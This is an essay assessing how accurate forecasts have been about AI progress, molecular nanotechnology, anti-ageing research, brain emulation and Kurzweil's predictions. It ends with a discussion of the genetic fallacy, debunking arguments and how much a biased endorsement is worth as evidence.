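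The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. The respondents had published at the leading AI conferences and had careers and reputations invested in the field. If those interests bias forecasts toward earlier dates, the bias was far too weak to offset whatever made them so cautious. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027, a forecast he calls "woefully off".

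Todd has an interest in finding that nearly everyone expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. He co-founded 80,000 Hours, an organisation that encourages people to work on the risks of AI, and when he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, readers accused him of believing company hype. The finding vindicates him, and even the error he admits is flattering, because his mistake was not going far enough. He also chose which forecasts to discuss. But he had given his formal forecasts in advance to a panel that also recorded other people's, and he includes one that may prove too optimistic, a median of $225 billion for the revenue of the leading AI companies by the end of 2026.

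He gives two reasons for the errors, neither of which involves anyone's wishes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old pace and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. If a model's score doubles from 2% to 4% and keeps doubling, the next results are 8% and 16%, and someone who expects another two points each time will be badly wrong within a few steps. Forecasters can underestimate how far they have to go, as Simon and Newell did in 1957, or how fast the field is moving, as recent forecasters did, without having a motive.

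The charge of over-optimism partly fits company leaders. Todd estimates that what they said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months. That delay is small for a short forecast, but if a promise made in 2026 for 2030 also took three times as long, the upper end of that range, it would come true in 2038.

### "AI 2027" and its revisions

The "AI 2027" scenario appeared in April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI, and a co-author, Alexander, described it at the time in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In the scenario, AI agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at programming to accelerate AI research itself, pass the human level around the middle of the year and reach superintelligence by early 2028. Gary Marcus called the scenario a work of fiction, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut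 o previziune sumbră* (2026), a Romanian article that retells a report in The Guardian.

Kokotajlo had earned credibility with a 2021 blog post predicting the next five years. Alexander calls the post a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of what followed, but lists some misses. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. He also expected a rise in AI propaganda, which never came.

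*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), published by the AI Futures Project in February 2026, put real progress at about 65% of the pace predicted in the group's AI 2027 scenario. Grouping the predictions by category gives between 58% and 66%, while averaging them one by one gives 75%, though the group thinks the second method is worse. The paper calculates that at 65% of the predicted pace, the events the scenario placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. By August the group had raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. The group was grading its own predictions, but its initial estimate of 65% suggests that it wasn't trying to make them look accurate.

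They also overestimated how much AI was helping programmers in early 2025. The AI Futures Project explains that METR's first trial, in which AI slowed experienced developers down, had not yet come out.

Their forecasts have moved in both directions. At the start of 2026 they expected fully autonomous programming only around the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, which newspapers reported as a retreat. Then the dates moved forward again. The table shows when two of the authors thought it as likely as not that a company would rather lose its human software engineers than give up AI for programming:

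| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The forecasters gave reasons for these changes that can be checked, which is some defence against the charge of deep hype. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) mainly cites newer models and faster measured growth in the length of programming tasks that AI can complete. The changes are still awkward for anyone planning around the forecasts, since Kokotajlo's date shifted by about two years in eight months. The full ranges show the uncertainty better than the medians do. In August, Lifland's range ran from June 2027 to October 2070, with a 10% chance that the true date was earlier and a 10% chance that it was later (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

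The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main reason was METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping. Less than three months earlier, the chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November had been under 4% in even their most aggressive model. Critics regard these forecasters as the most excitable in the field, but they had underestimated how soon AI would speed up progress.

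It is unclear how much the METR report can support. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) explains that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors. METR would not have been surprised if the true pace were anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times the old one. At 1.3 times, there would be little reason to bring any date forward by years. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also expects rapid progress, but he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the normal expectation.

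People who fear AI have not always predicted that it would arrive soon. The most influential forecast of the early 2020s within the AI safety community came from Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR. In 2020 she estimated how much computing power human-level AI might need, for example by comparing it with the brain, and calculated when developers could afford that much. Her estimate centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges this about twenty years too late. That judgment relies on other people's current forecasts, so her estimate could still turn out to be right.

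Another much-discussed essay, "Situational Awareness" by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted in 2024 that AGI would arrive by 2027. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of its predictions and finds three on track, one clearly wrong, and four still open or too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that openly available models would fall well behind the leading companies' private ones.

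### Misses by well-known people

Famous forecasters' predictions give a different impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks the most prominent public predictions, had settled five of them by August 2026, and four had failed.

The oldest forecast is Geoffrey Hinton's from 2016, when he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and hospitals still can't find enough of them. In a June 2026 interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), Hinton gave two reasons for his mistake. One was that cheaper readings lead hospitals to order more scans. If AI lets a radiologist read 25% more scans a day, for example, and hospitals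 then order 40% more, they need 12% more radiologists. The other was that he had based his idea of the job on a former student who disliked people and only interpreted scans. This misunderstanding of radiologists' work was a worse fault in his forecast than expecting the software too early.

Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 failed more plainly. Marcus had offered to bet a million dollars against it and would have won. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025 and materially change what companies produce. The website marks this as a miss, although Altman said only that it "may" happen.

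Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. It wasn't, but Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's own code contributions in September. The forecast therefore came true about a year late at one company that is unusually keen to use AI, and it may take longer to come true for software in general.

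The only success was an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The website credits this to Yudkowsky because he had bet on it against Paul Christiano, another researcher who worries about AI. Yudkowsky had put the chance at at least 16% and Christiano at about 8%, so Yudkowsky was closer, but he hadn't predicted that it would happen.

Five high-profile predictions are weak evidence about forecasters as a whole. The State of AI Report, an annual survey of the field, publishes about ten predictions each year and grades them the next. State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 of the 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Useful forecasts carry some risk of failing, so getting 48% fully correct is not necessarily a poor result. Without stated probabilities, it is hard to tell whether the forecasters were overconfident.

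Sceptics have also made wrong forecasts, more often about what AI could do. In March 2022, Marcus published an essay titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". In July 2025, when the former Google chief Eric Schmidt forecast the kind of mathematical progress that arrived the next year, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd. The linguist Noam Chomsky and two colleagues wrote in 2023 that chatbots might well misunderstand the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to", because they can't explain the rules of English syntax. Today's models interpret the sentence correctly and can explain the rule.

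Marcus's record is better on dates. He has long held that forecasts of imminent AGI were "widely off the mark", and those that named 2025 were wrong. But he mistakenly treated the faults of particular models as evidence about the whole method.

### Better machines in an ordinary economy

Several of the enthusiasts' failed forecasts were about jobs and companies, while several of the sceptics' were about AI's abilities. Richard Hanania makes the same distinction. He thinks that people who said AI would get much better very fast "have clearly been correct", and that this makes the lack of disruption more puzzling. He asks where the growth, job losses and changes to daily life are.

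The figures for late 2026 are not enough to settle his question. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year before, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the past two years. The economy as a whole grew at an annual rate of 4.3%, but Axios attributed the latest upward revision partly to business investment in AI. Spending on data centres reflects what investors expect from AI, and would raise output for a while even if they were mistaken. Employment data give a stronger hint. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who study the labour market at Stanford, found in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, without any widespread loss of jobs.

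Todd and most of the people whose forecasts he scored had expected that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". The absence of an economic upheaval therefore counts against Altman's hopes for 2025 much more than against the typical expert's forecast. It is also too early for national statistics to reflect the most striking mathematical results, which date from September to November 2026.

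Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had offered an explanation in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed economies as fast as people and organisations learned to use them. A hospital that buys a better program still has to test it, train staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and rearrange the work around it.

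Kapoor and Narayanan have since joined Rishi Bommasani to found a research organisation on this view, so they too now have a stake in it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They object both to people who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and to people who treat existing institutions as fixed. In medicine, their example, enthusiasts say AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, and opponents reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the trials but ask whether some testing could safely be made faster.

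Kapoor and colleagues also dispute how much the capability record proves. They argue that progress has been fastest on tasks where a computer can easily check the answer, and they see a "growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the results. The successes in mathematics and programming fit this pattern, since proofs can be checked line by line and programs can be tested. If the gap lasts, it would be a serious obstacle to AI that runs its own research, because there is no similar way to check the choice of which question to study. But sceptics have named many such obstacles before, and Kapoor and colleagues sensibly plan to repeat the tests with each new generation of models.

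Dan Williams doubts that superintelligence will come within a few years and transform the world almost at once. He calls his position "responsible AI scepticism". It rules out dismissing current AI systems as fancy autocomplete, denying that they can do things they already do, and confidently predicting that progress is about to stop. He starts from the general point that crazy things rarely happen, so an extraordinary forecast needs extraordinary evidence. He admits that no argument he knows, including this one, is decisive, and thinks governments should take the possibility of being wrong very seriously.

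The recent record weakens his general reason for scepticism but doesn't eliminate it. In 2022, an AI winning a gold medal in a mathematics contest within three years also seemed crazy, and the superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance out of default scepticism. But predicting the largest and fastest economic change in history is far bolder than predicting a high score in a contest, and the same caution made the superforecasters less wrong than the specialists about hydrogen and carbon capture.

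### Short-run accuracy and long-run fears

In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The organisers had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose estimates of catastrophe to trust, but it did not.

This was a weak test because it covered only 38 questions and most participants were about equally accurate. Someone who was right about AI and wrong about hydrogen would also have received a middling score. A more basic problem is that even ten years of accurate forecasts about test scores would not test someone's forecasts of superintelligence or extinction. Test scores depend on how quickly models improve at something they already do. Superintelligence also requires the improvement to continue past the best people at tasks nobody can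 easily mark, and extinction further requires that such machines would act against humanity and that nobody could stop them.

Christiano underestimated how well AI would do at the Olympiad. In November 2026, Mother Jones reports, he said there was a "reasonable chance" that within six months AI would cause a disaster killing very large numbers of people, or the overthrow of a government. That view is unusual even among people who fear AI. His earlier underestimate is not evidence for or against it. If neither event happens by May 2027, that won't prove him wrong, because he said only that there was a reasonable chance.

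The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the specialists 9%. If he does say so, it would be another large surprise for both groups, but it would not test their estimates of extinction by 2100.

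## How other transhumanist hopes have fared

Nobody can yet judge forecasts of superintelligence, but many who believe in it also made other long-range promises, some of them decades ago. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Eric Drexler, then at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, warned about thinking machines and molecular robots in the same sentence. Kurzweil has promised both, along with an end to ageing and the copying of minds. The same circles discussed all these ideas. In *Re: SciAm: nano and cryonics*, Finney (2001) shared a chemist's attack on molecular robots with the Extropians, a transhumanist mailing list, under a heading that also covered freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them.

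These hopes have not all failed, so enthusiasm of this kind is not a reliable sign of error. Comparing how they have fared helps to show what an observer can infer from enthusiasm.

### Building with molecules

Chemists usually mix substances and let the molecules collide at random. Drexler proposed *molecular assemblers*, machines that would hold reactive molecules and bring them together at exactly the right spot, building an object piece by piece as a factory does. Even at a billion atoms a second, one assembler would need about 19 million years to put together 12 grams of carbon, so assemblers would first have to build more assemblers. With enough of them, Drexler expected people to make almost anything without pollution, settle the solar system and come close to immortality.

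Drexler's best-known critic, Richard Smalley, also had high hopes for nanotechnology. Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, said that reading Drexler's book had started his own work in the field. But he thought assemblers were impossible, and explained why in a 1997 interview with Pescovitz, *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*. Between 10 and 20 neighbouring atoms take part in a typical reaction, and each can move in three directions, so an assembler might have to control as many as 60 motions at once. It would need a finger for each atom, and fingers made of atoms are too big to fit in the space (the "fat fingers" problem). The fingers would also stick to the atoms they were carrying and fail to release them in the right place ("sticky fingers"). In Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001), he answered "never" to the question of when assemblers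 would arrive.

Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers. Chemical & Engineering News printed the two men's letters on the point in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). Drexler pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines in living cells, join molecules precisely without gripping every atom. Smalley accepted this but said that enzymes work only in water, and that living things can't make steel or a crystal of silicon. He said Drexler would have to explain an entirely new chemistry if he meant to do without water.

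Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. He said computers would direct tiny conveyors and arms, which would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. If a reaction still gave the wrong product, engineers would choose a different reaction. Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together usually produces an unwanted reaction, and that the reactions that worked reliably would make "a very, very short list".

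By this point Drexler and Smalley disagreed mainly about how long that list was. Smalley had told Pescovitz in 1997 that a robot hand could probably build with atoms if it had a catalyst or enzyme at its fingertip. His claim about water was weaker, and according to the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004), Drexler had found no scientist willing to endorse it. They also questioned each other's influence. Smalley had called the assembler community "a fan club" and feared that frightening stories would turn the public against nanotechnology, while Drexler warned of a backlash if scientists calmed people with false claims. None of this helped readers judge how many reactions would work.

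Nobody has built an assembler, but experimenters have recently begun to test the chemistry. For more than three decades, researchers have pushed atoms around on surfaces with the needle of a scanning tunnelling microscope, which ends in a few atoms. The company CBN Nano Technologies reversed this arrangement, using molecules standing on a surface as tools to build on the tip of the needle. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) describes how the company's researchers used one of these molecules to pull hydrogen from the tip. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026) reports that they then placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on silicon, and *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026) reports that they removed silicon atoms. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* adds that they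 have formed bonds between carbon atoms by repeating such steps, and that the co-authors include Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two of Drexler's long-standing allies.

These reactions don't need water or enzymes, which counts against Smalley's broadest claim. His narrower claim has held up better, since the list of demonstrated reactions is still short and covers little besides silicon, hydrogen and carbon. In 2025 the researchers still listed bringing several molecules in turn to the same spot as an unsolved problem, and building a machine this way would require doing that many times. Drexler's supporters in the Nanofactory Collaboration say the first full description of a possible route to a working factory came in 2025, 39 years after his book.

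### Repairing the ageing body

Aubrey de Grey, a researcher in Cambridge, treats ageing as damage that the body does to itself in the course of living. His programme, Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS), lists seven kinds of damage, including lost cells, worn-out cells that do not die, and waste that builds up inside and between cells. He proposed to repair each kind periodically without first finding all its causes. Live Science reported in 2006 that he claimed medicine could eliminate the harmful effects of ageing within 25 years.

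Times Higher Education's *Do you want to live to be 800?* reports that many specialists thought this had no support in existing science and was damaging their field. But Jason Pontin, the editor of MIT's magazine Technology Review, could not find a working specialist who would refute it in detail. They may have thought it too silly to be worth their time, or they may have rejected it without examining it. To find out, the magazine offered a prize in July 2005 to any molecular biologist working on ageing who could show that SENS was "so wrong that it is unworthy of learned debate". The magazine put up half of the $20,000 and a foundation co-founded by de Grey put up the rest, according to Bionity's *De Grey Technology Review controversy*.

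The judges, who included the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the geneticist Craig Venter, rejected all three entries in July 2006. *On the SENS Challenge Result*, a post on Fight Aging!, a blog that favours life extension, quotes Venter's view that the biologist Preston Estep and his co-authors had not shown SENS to be unworthy of discussion, but that its proponents "have not made a compelling case for it". *SENS survives Pontin's challenge* (2006) quotes the judges as saying that "the conventional wisdom is usually correct", but that radical ideas occasionally turn out to be true.

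Neither side took this as a draw. In *Preston Estep et al. Dissent*, Estep (2006) repeated that SENS had many features of pseudoscience, including misleading claims. Pontin gave Estep's team the magazine's half of the money anyway. De Grey thought the result showed that his colleagues had been unwise to denounce him so strongly. He had a point about their confidence, but the prize set him a very low bar, and a plan that deserves debate can still be wrong.

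One of today's most prominent approaches was not yet available to either side. In August 2006, a month after the verdict, the Japanese biologist Shinya Yamanaka and a colleague reported that four factors can return an adult mouse cell to an embryo-like state. Researchers now hope that a partial dose will make old cells work like young ones without changing their cell type. The News International's *Will aging end by 2032?* reported in June 2026 that Life Biosciences planned the first human trial that year. The trial would use a virus to deliver three of the four factors into the eyes of patients with damaged optic nerves. Another company, NewLimit, says it has a prototype drug that restores lost function in some human cells.

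Work on de Grey's list has had some success in animals. In 2016 a Mayo Clinic team reported that mice lived longer when their worn-out cells were cleared out. But as Ynetnews' *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* explains, most of this research is still in cells, animals or small early human studies, and much of it targets particular diseases. A treatment that restored sight would be valuable, but it would repair one tissue while the rest of the body kept ageing. Life expectancy has also become harder to raise. Most of the twentieth century's gains came from preventing early deaths with vaccines, antibiotics and clean water, and the longest-living countries have few such deaths left to prevent.

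### Copying a brain

Mind uploading has the furthest to go. It would require a *brain emulation*, a computer model that reproduces a brain's parts and how they interact. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, divides the work into recording the brain's activity, mapping its wiring and building a working model from both. Uploading a person would mean doing all this for that person's brain in enough detail to keep its memories, and nobody knows how much detail that is.

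| Brain | Neurons | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Wiring mapped in 1986, but no convincing emulation yet |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Wiring of a whole adult brain published in 2024 |
| Mouse | About 70 million | Wiring mapped in small pieces |
| Human | About 86 billion | Wiring mapped in tiny fragments |

The worm shows that a wiring diagram is not enough to emulate a brain, because it doesn't show how strongly each connection acts or how it changes with experience. Recording is further behind than mapping, and nobody has yet recorded the activity of any animal's entire brain neuron by neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues consider the shortage of such data a bigger obstacle than computers or algorithms. They still think faithful emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and bees, could be possible within the decade for a few hundred million dollars.

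Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, that imaging a whole mouse brain would occupy 20 electron microscopes for about five years and cost $200–300 million. Paying people to correct the computer's tracing of the neurons would cost another $7–21 billion. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons. At the same cost per neuron, imaging it would cost about $250–370 billion and correcting the tracing $9–26 trillion. Better software could eliminate most of the correction cost but not the imaging cost, and the result would be only a map of the neurons. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human emulation as "likely a few decades away".

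AI did not have to wait for any of this, since engineers built today's models without copying a brain.

### Scoring Kurzweil

Kurzweil's forecasts allow a closer comparison, because one enthusiast made predictions in all these fields and gave dates. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009 and 2019. Stuart Armstrong, who also worked on the database of AI predictions, divided the text into separate statements and asked volunteers to judge them. *Assessing Kurzweil* gives the results for 2009, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives those for 2019:

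| Year predicted | Statements | Assessors | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 172 | Nine volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| 2009 | 172 | A separate group of volunteers | 30% | 57% |
| 2019 | 105 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 67% |

Kurzweil's accuracy fell as he looked further ahead, though the size of the fall depends on which group's assessment of the 2009 predictions one accepts. For 2019, 52% of the judgements were outright "false". Many of the statements were specific, so 42% for a ten-year forecast is respectable. Kurzweil's claim that he got 127 out of 147 right, or 86%, is harder to defend. Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, checked a list that one of Kurzweil's admirers had cited for that figure and found 7% correct. Such scores vary partly because forecasts are vague and partly because one mistake can make several statements false. All five of the 2019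 statements that the assessors unanimously called false were about virtual reality and three-dimensional phone calls.

These totals combine all subjects. One reader of Armstrong's results thought that Kurzweil had overestimated change in hardware and biology but had done much better on software, such as speech recognition and machine translation. That is only an impression, but some of his best-known forecasts fit it:

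| Forecast | Made | Due | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer beats people at chess | 1990 | 2000 | Happened in 1997 |
| A machine passes for a person in conversation | 2005 | 2029 | Not yet due, but chatbots already pass short tests |
| Life expectancy rises by more than a year every year | 2001 | 2011 | Missed |
| Molecular assembly helps to overcome poverty and disease | 2003 | 2020s | Laboratory experiments on a few atoms |

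The chess forecast comes from *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), and the one about assembly from Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*. Kurzweil has kept 2029 as his date for human-level AI. Many people once thought that absurdly early, but it is now later than some well-known forecasts. He has repeatedly pushed back his date for defeating ageing. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, expected medicine to add more than a year to life expectancy every year "within ten years". In 2016 he said this would happen by about 2029. In April 2026 he said 2032, according to a Korean newspaper report by 이 (2026), *2032년 이후 노화로 죽지 않는 시대 온다…AI로 수명 되돌려*.

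His own figures don't show the acceleration he predicted. In 2001 he wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, and in 2026 he put the gain at four months. Even the earlier figure was too high by Luu's calculation, which found that Americans were gaining about 0.2 years annually and the longest-lived groups only 0.1.

A critic could say that Kurzweil's predictions were most wrong where he had the most to gain. He openly hopes to escape death, and he will be 84 in 2032, about when he would expect rescue according to the Maes-Garreau law. But he was just as wrong about virtual reality, which wouldn't help him live longer. Luu's explanation, which covers both errors, is that Kurzweil assumed nearly everything would improve exponentially, as computing had for decades, without looking closely at what was driving each trend. The assumption worked best for software,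 which benefits directly from faster computers.

### What could have told the hopes apart

An observer in 2003 who knew only that transhumanists were excited about all four technologies could not have guessed which would advance fastest. Smalley's short list would have been more useful, because the observer could have used it to decide what to count. Figures on life expectancy, the number of neurons researchers could record, or the cost of computing would also have been more useful. Technical objections can fail too, as Dreyfus's did when he concluded that digital computers were the wrong kind of machine. But when a critic names an obstacle, people can at least notice if somebody overcomes it.

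Differences in effort complicate the comparison. Companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, while Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Slow progress in such a small field is weak evidence that the goal is impossible. But a lack of money only partly explains the slow progress. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which began in 2013 with roughly €1 billion for a decade, took over some aims of an earlier attempt to simulate a rodent's brain, and several of those aims proved harder than expected.

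The hopes also depend on one another. In 2016 Kurzweil expected tiny robots in the bloodstream to defeat ageing by taking over from the immune system. Now he relies on AI to search through millions of possible treatments and test them on simulated people. He told an interviewer this would be happening by 2030. If he is right, success in AI could still make his medical forecast come true. Researchers would first have to show that simulated patients respond to a new drug as real patients do, which they can check one drug at a time, well before 2032.

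## Whether a motive for a belief bears on feasibility

Kurzweil hopes to escape death and to bring back his father. Suppose a psychologist could prove that he would never have predicted human-level AI by 2029 without those hopes. We would learn a good deal about Kurzweil, but the proof would be a reason to lower an estimate of what engineers can build only to the extent that the estimate relied on his word.

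### The genetic fallacy and Bulverism

People commit the *genetic fallacy* when they reject a claim because of where the belief came from, without examining the reasons for it. The German chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of the ring shape of the benzene molecule after dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail. Other chemists could test the idea, and it was right, even though dreams are an unreliable source of chemistry. An example of the fallacy in the AI debate would be "Kurzweil is afraid of dying, so machines will not match human intelligence."

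Bulverism, the charge made against deBoer on The Motte, is a version of this in which the critic assumes that the claim is false. C. S. Lewis invented the word in a 1941 essay, part of which Futility Closet (2023) reprints. In the essay, its imaginary founder, Ezekiel Bulver, is five when he hears his father say, correctly, that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies, "Oh you say that because you are a man", and Bulver decides that he never has to refute anybody.

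Lewis accepted psychological explanations of a belief, but only after critics had shown that the belief was wrong. By that standard it is fair to ask why Kurzweil expected life expectancy to rise so fast, because it didn't. Luu's answer is Kurzweil's faith in exponential trends, which explains more of his mistakes than a fear of death does.

Lewis also gave the example of believing, after doing his accounts, that he has a large balance at the bank. He wrote that anyone who wants to know whether this is wishful thinking has to work through the sum, and could never find out by examining Lewis's state of mind. That is good advice for someone who can see the accounts. A friend who is thinking of lending him money but can't see them has only his word, which should count for less if the friend knows that Lewis always believes he is rich. Most people who hear forecasts about AI are in the friend's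 position.

### What a biased endorsement is worth

In a *debunking argument*, someone tries to show that a belief is unjustified because its cause would have produced it even if it were false. Suppose you believe a book about events on a distant planet, and then learn that its author wrote it as fiction. You have lost your reason for believing that the events happened, but you have gained no evidence that they didn't. You should therefore return to the view you held before reading the book, which was presumably that such events were very unlikely.

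In *You just believe that because* (2010), the philosopher Roger White examines when such arguments work. He begins with a harmless case, in which he believes that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both explains and justifies the belief. Every belief has causes, so a critic achieves nothing by merely pointing one out. The objection "you just believe that because" has force when the cause has no connection with the truth, as it would if White thought the baby was a boy only because he had hoped Tom would have a son.

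Even then, White resists the idea that people must give up a belief as soon as they learn that something irrelevant influenced it. He suggests that much of the worry comes from discovering that equally capable people disagree. The philosopher G. A. Cohen described a well-known case from his own life. Like most of his fellow students at Oxford, he accepted a technical distinction about meaning, and he suspected that he would have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard, where most people rejected it. A programmer whose first job was in Berkeley could have the same worry about superintelligence, and so could a linguist who learned the subject from Chomsky. In each case the person may still have good arguments, and the discovery is a reason to recheck those arguments.

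Some invented numbers show how much a biased endorsement is worth. Start with a 20% probability that a technology is feasible, and suppose that an enthusiastic community would endorse it 90% of the time if it is. The value of the endorsement then depends on how often the community would endorse it if it is *not* feasible. Out of 1,000 such technologies, 200 would be feasible, and the community would endorse 180 of them:

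| Chance of endorsement if not feasible | Feasible and endorsed | Not feasible but endorsed | Probability that an endorsed technology is feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 180 | 720 | 20% |
| 60% | 180 | 480 | 27% |
| 10% | 180 | 80 | 69% |

If a community would endorse the technology 90% of the time whether or not it is feasible, its endorsement provides no information, so the probability stays at 20%. A community that endorses 60% of infeasible technologies is badly biased, but its endorsement still raises the probability a little. The calculation is quicker with odds, where a probability of 20% is 1 to 4. In the last row, an endorsement is nine times as likely if the technology is feasible, so the odds become 9 to 4, or 69%.

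Suppose a reader believed the community was as discerning as in the last row, then learns that it would have endorsed almost anything. The reader's estimate should fall from 69% to 20%. This 49-point fall only removes what the endorsement had wrongly added, though it can easily feel like evidence against the technology. If the reader also knows of a successful experiment that was four times as likely if the technology is feasible than if it isn't, the estimate should be 50%, regardless of the community's bias.

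To push the estimate below 20%, a critic would have to show that the community prefers technologies that can't work. If it endorsed 60% of the feasible technologies and 90% of the infeasible ones, its support would lower the probability to 14%. Such a preference is possible, because a promoter who wants never to be found out might choose goals that are permanently out of reach. Belsunces Gonçalves suspects roughly this of AGI, but he assumes that AGI is infeasible, so his account can't also be evidence that it is.

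A critic could instead attack the 20%. Suppose the reader started at 5% and moved to 20% after reading articles by members of the same community. If those articles added only more endorsement, the reader should return to 5%. This is a much better and more honest reason for scepticism, but it still only removes support.

The table also implies that a biased community's doubts are stronger evidence than its enthusiasm. In the middle row, the community declines to endorse 20 feasible technologies and 320 infeasible ones, so its refusal cuts the probability of feasibility from 20% to about 6%, while its support raises it only to 27%. By this reasoning, the AI 2027 forecasters' move to later dates at the start of 2026 deserved more attention than another early date would have.

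Nobody knows how likely transhumanists are to endorse an infeasible technology. But many who were excited about AI were also excited about molecular assemblers, mind uploading and an end to ageing, which suggests that they would have endorsed most such ideas whether or not they were feasible. Their enthusiasm alone is therefore weak evidence that any one of these ideas is feasible.

### Checking the argument instead of the speaker

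An endorsement is a form of testimony, since the speaker asks listeners for their trust. Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* separates testimony from argument because the source of testimony affects how much it is worth. A known liar's word is worth little, but even the worst people sometimes make good arguments.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, put the distinction in terms of probability. He imagined a famous geologist and a teenager with a long arrest record who each make a surprising claim about rocks. A listener might sensibly give the geologist's claim a 90% chance of being true and the teenager's 10%. But if both then present equally good technical arguments, with references that check out, the geologist's fame adds very little evidence that his claim is true.

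He explained this with a slippery pavement. A sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, and while it is running there is a 90% chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, and learning that it is also night changes nothing, because night affects the pavement only by way of the sprinkler. Statisticians say that the sprinkler *screens off* the night. Yudkowsky thinks argument and authority are related in the same way. If something is true, there tend to be arguments and evidence for it, and experts believe it because they have seen them. For someone who has the whole argument,

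P(true | argument, expert's belief) = P(true | argument).

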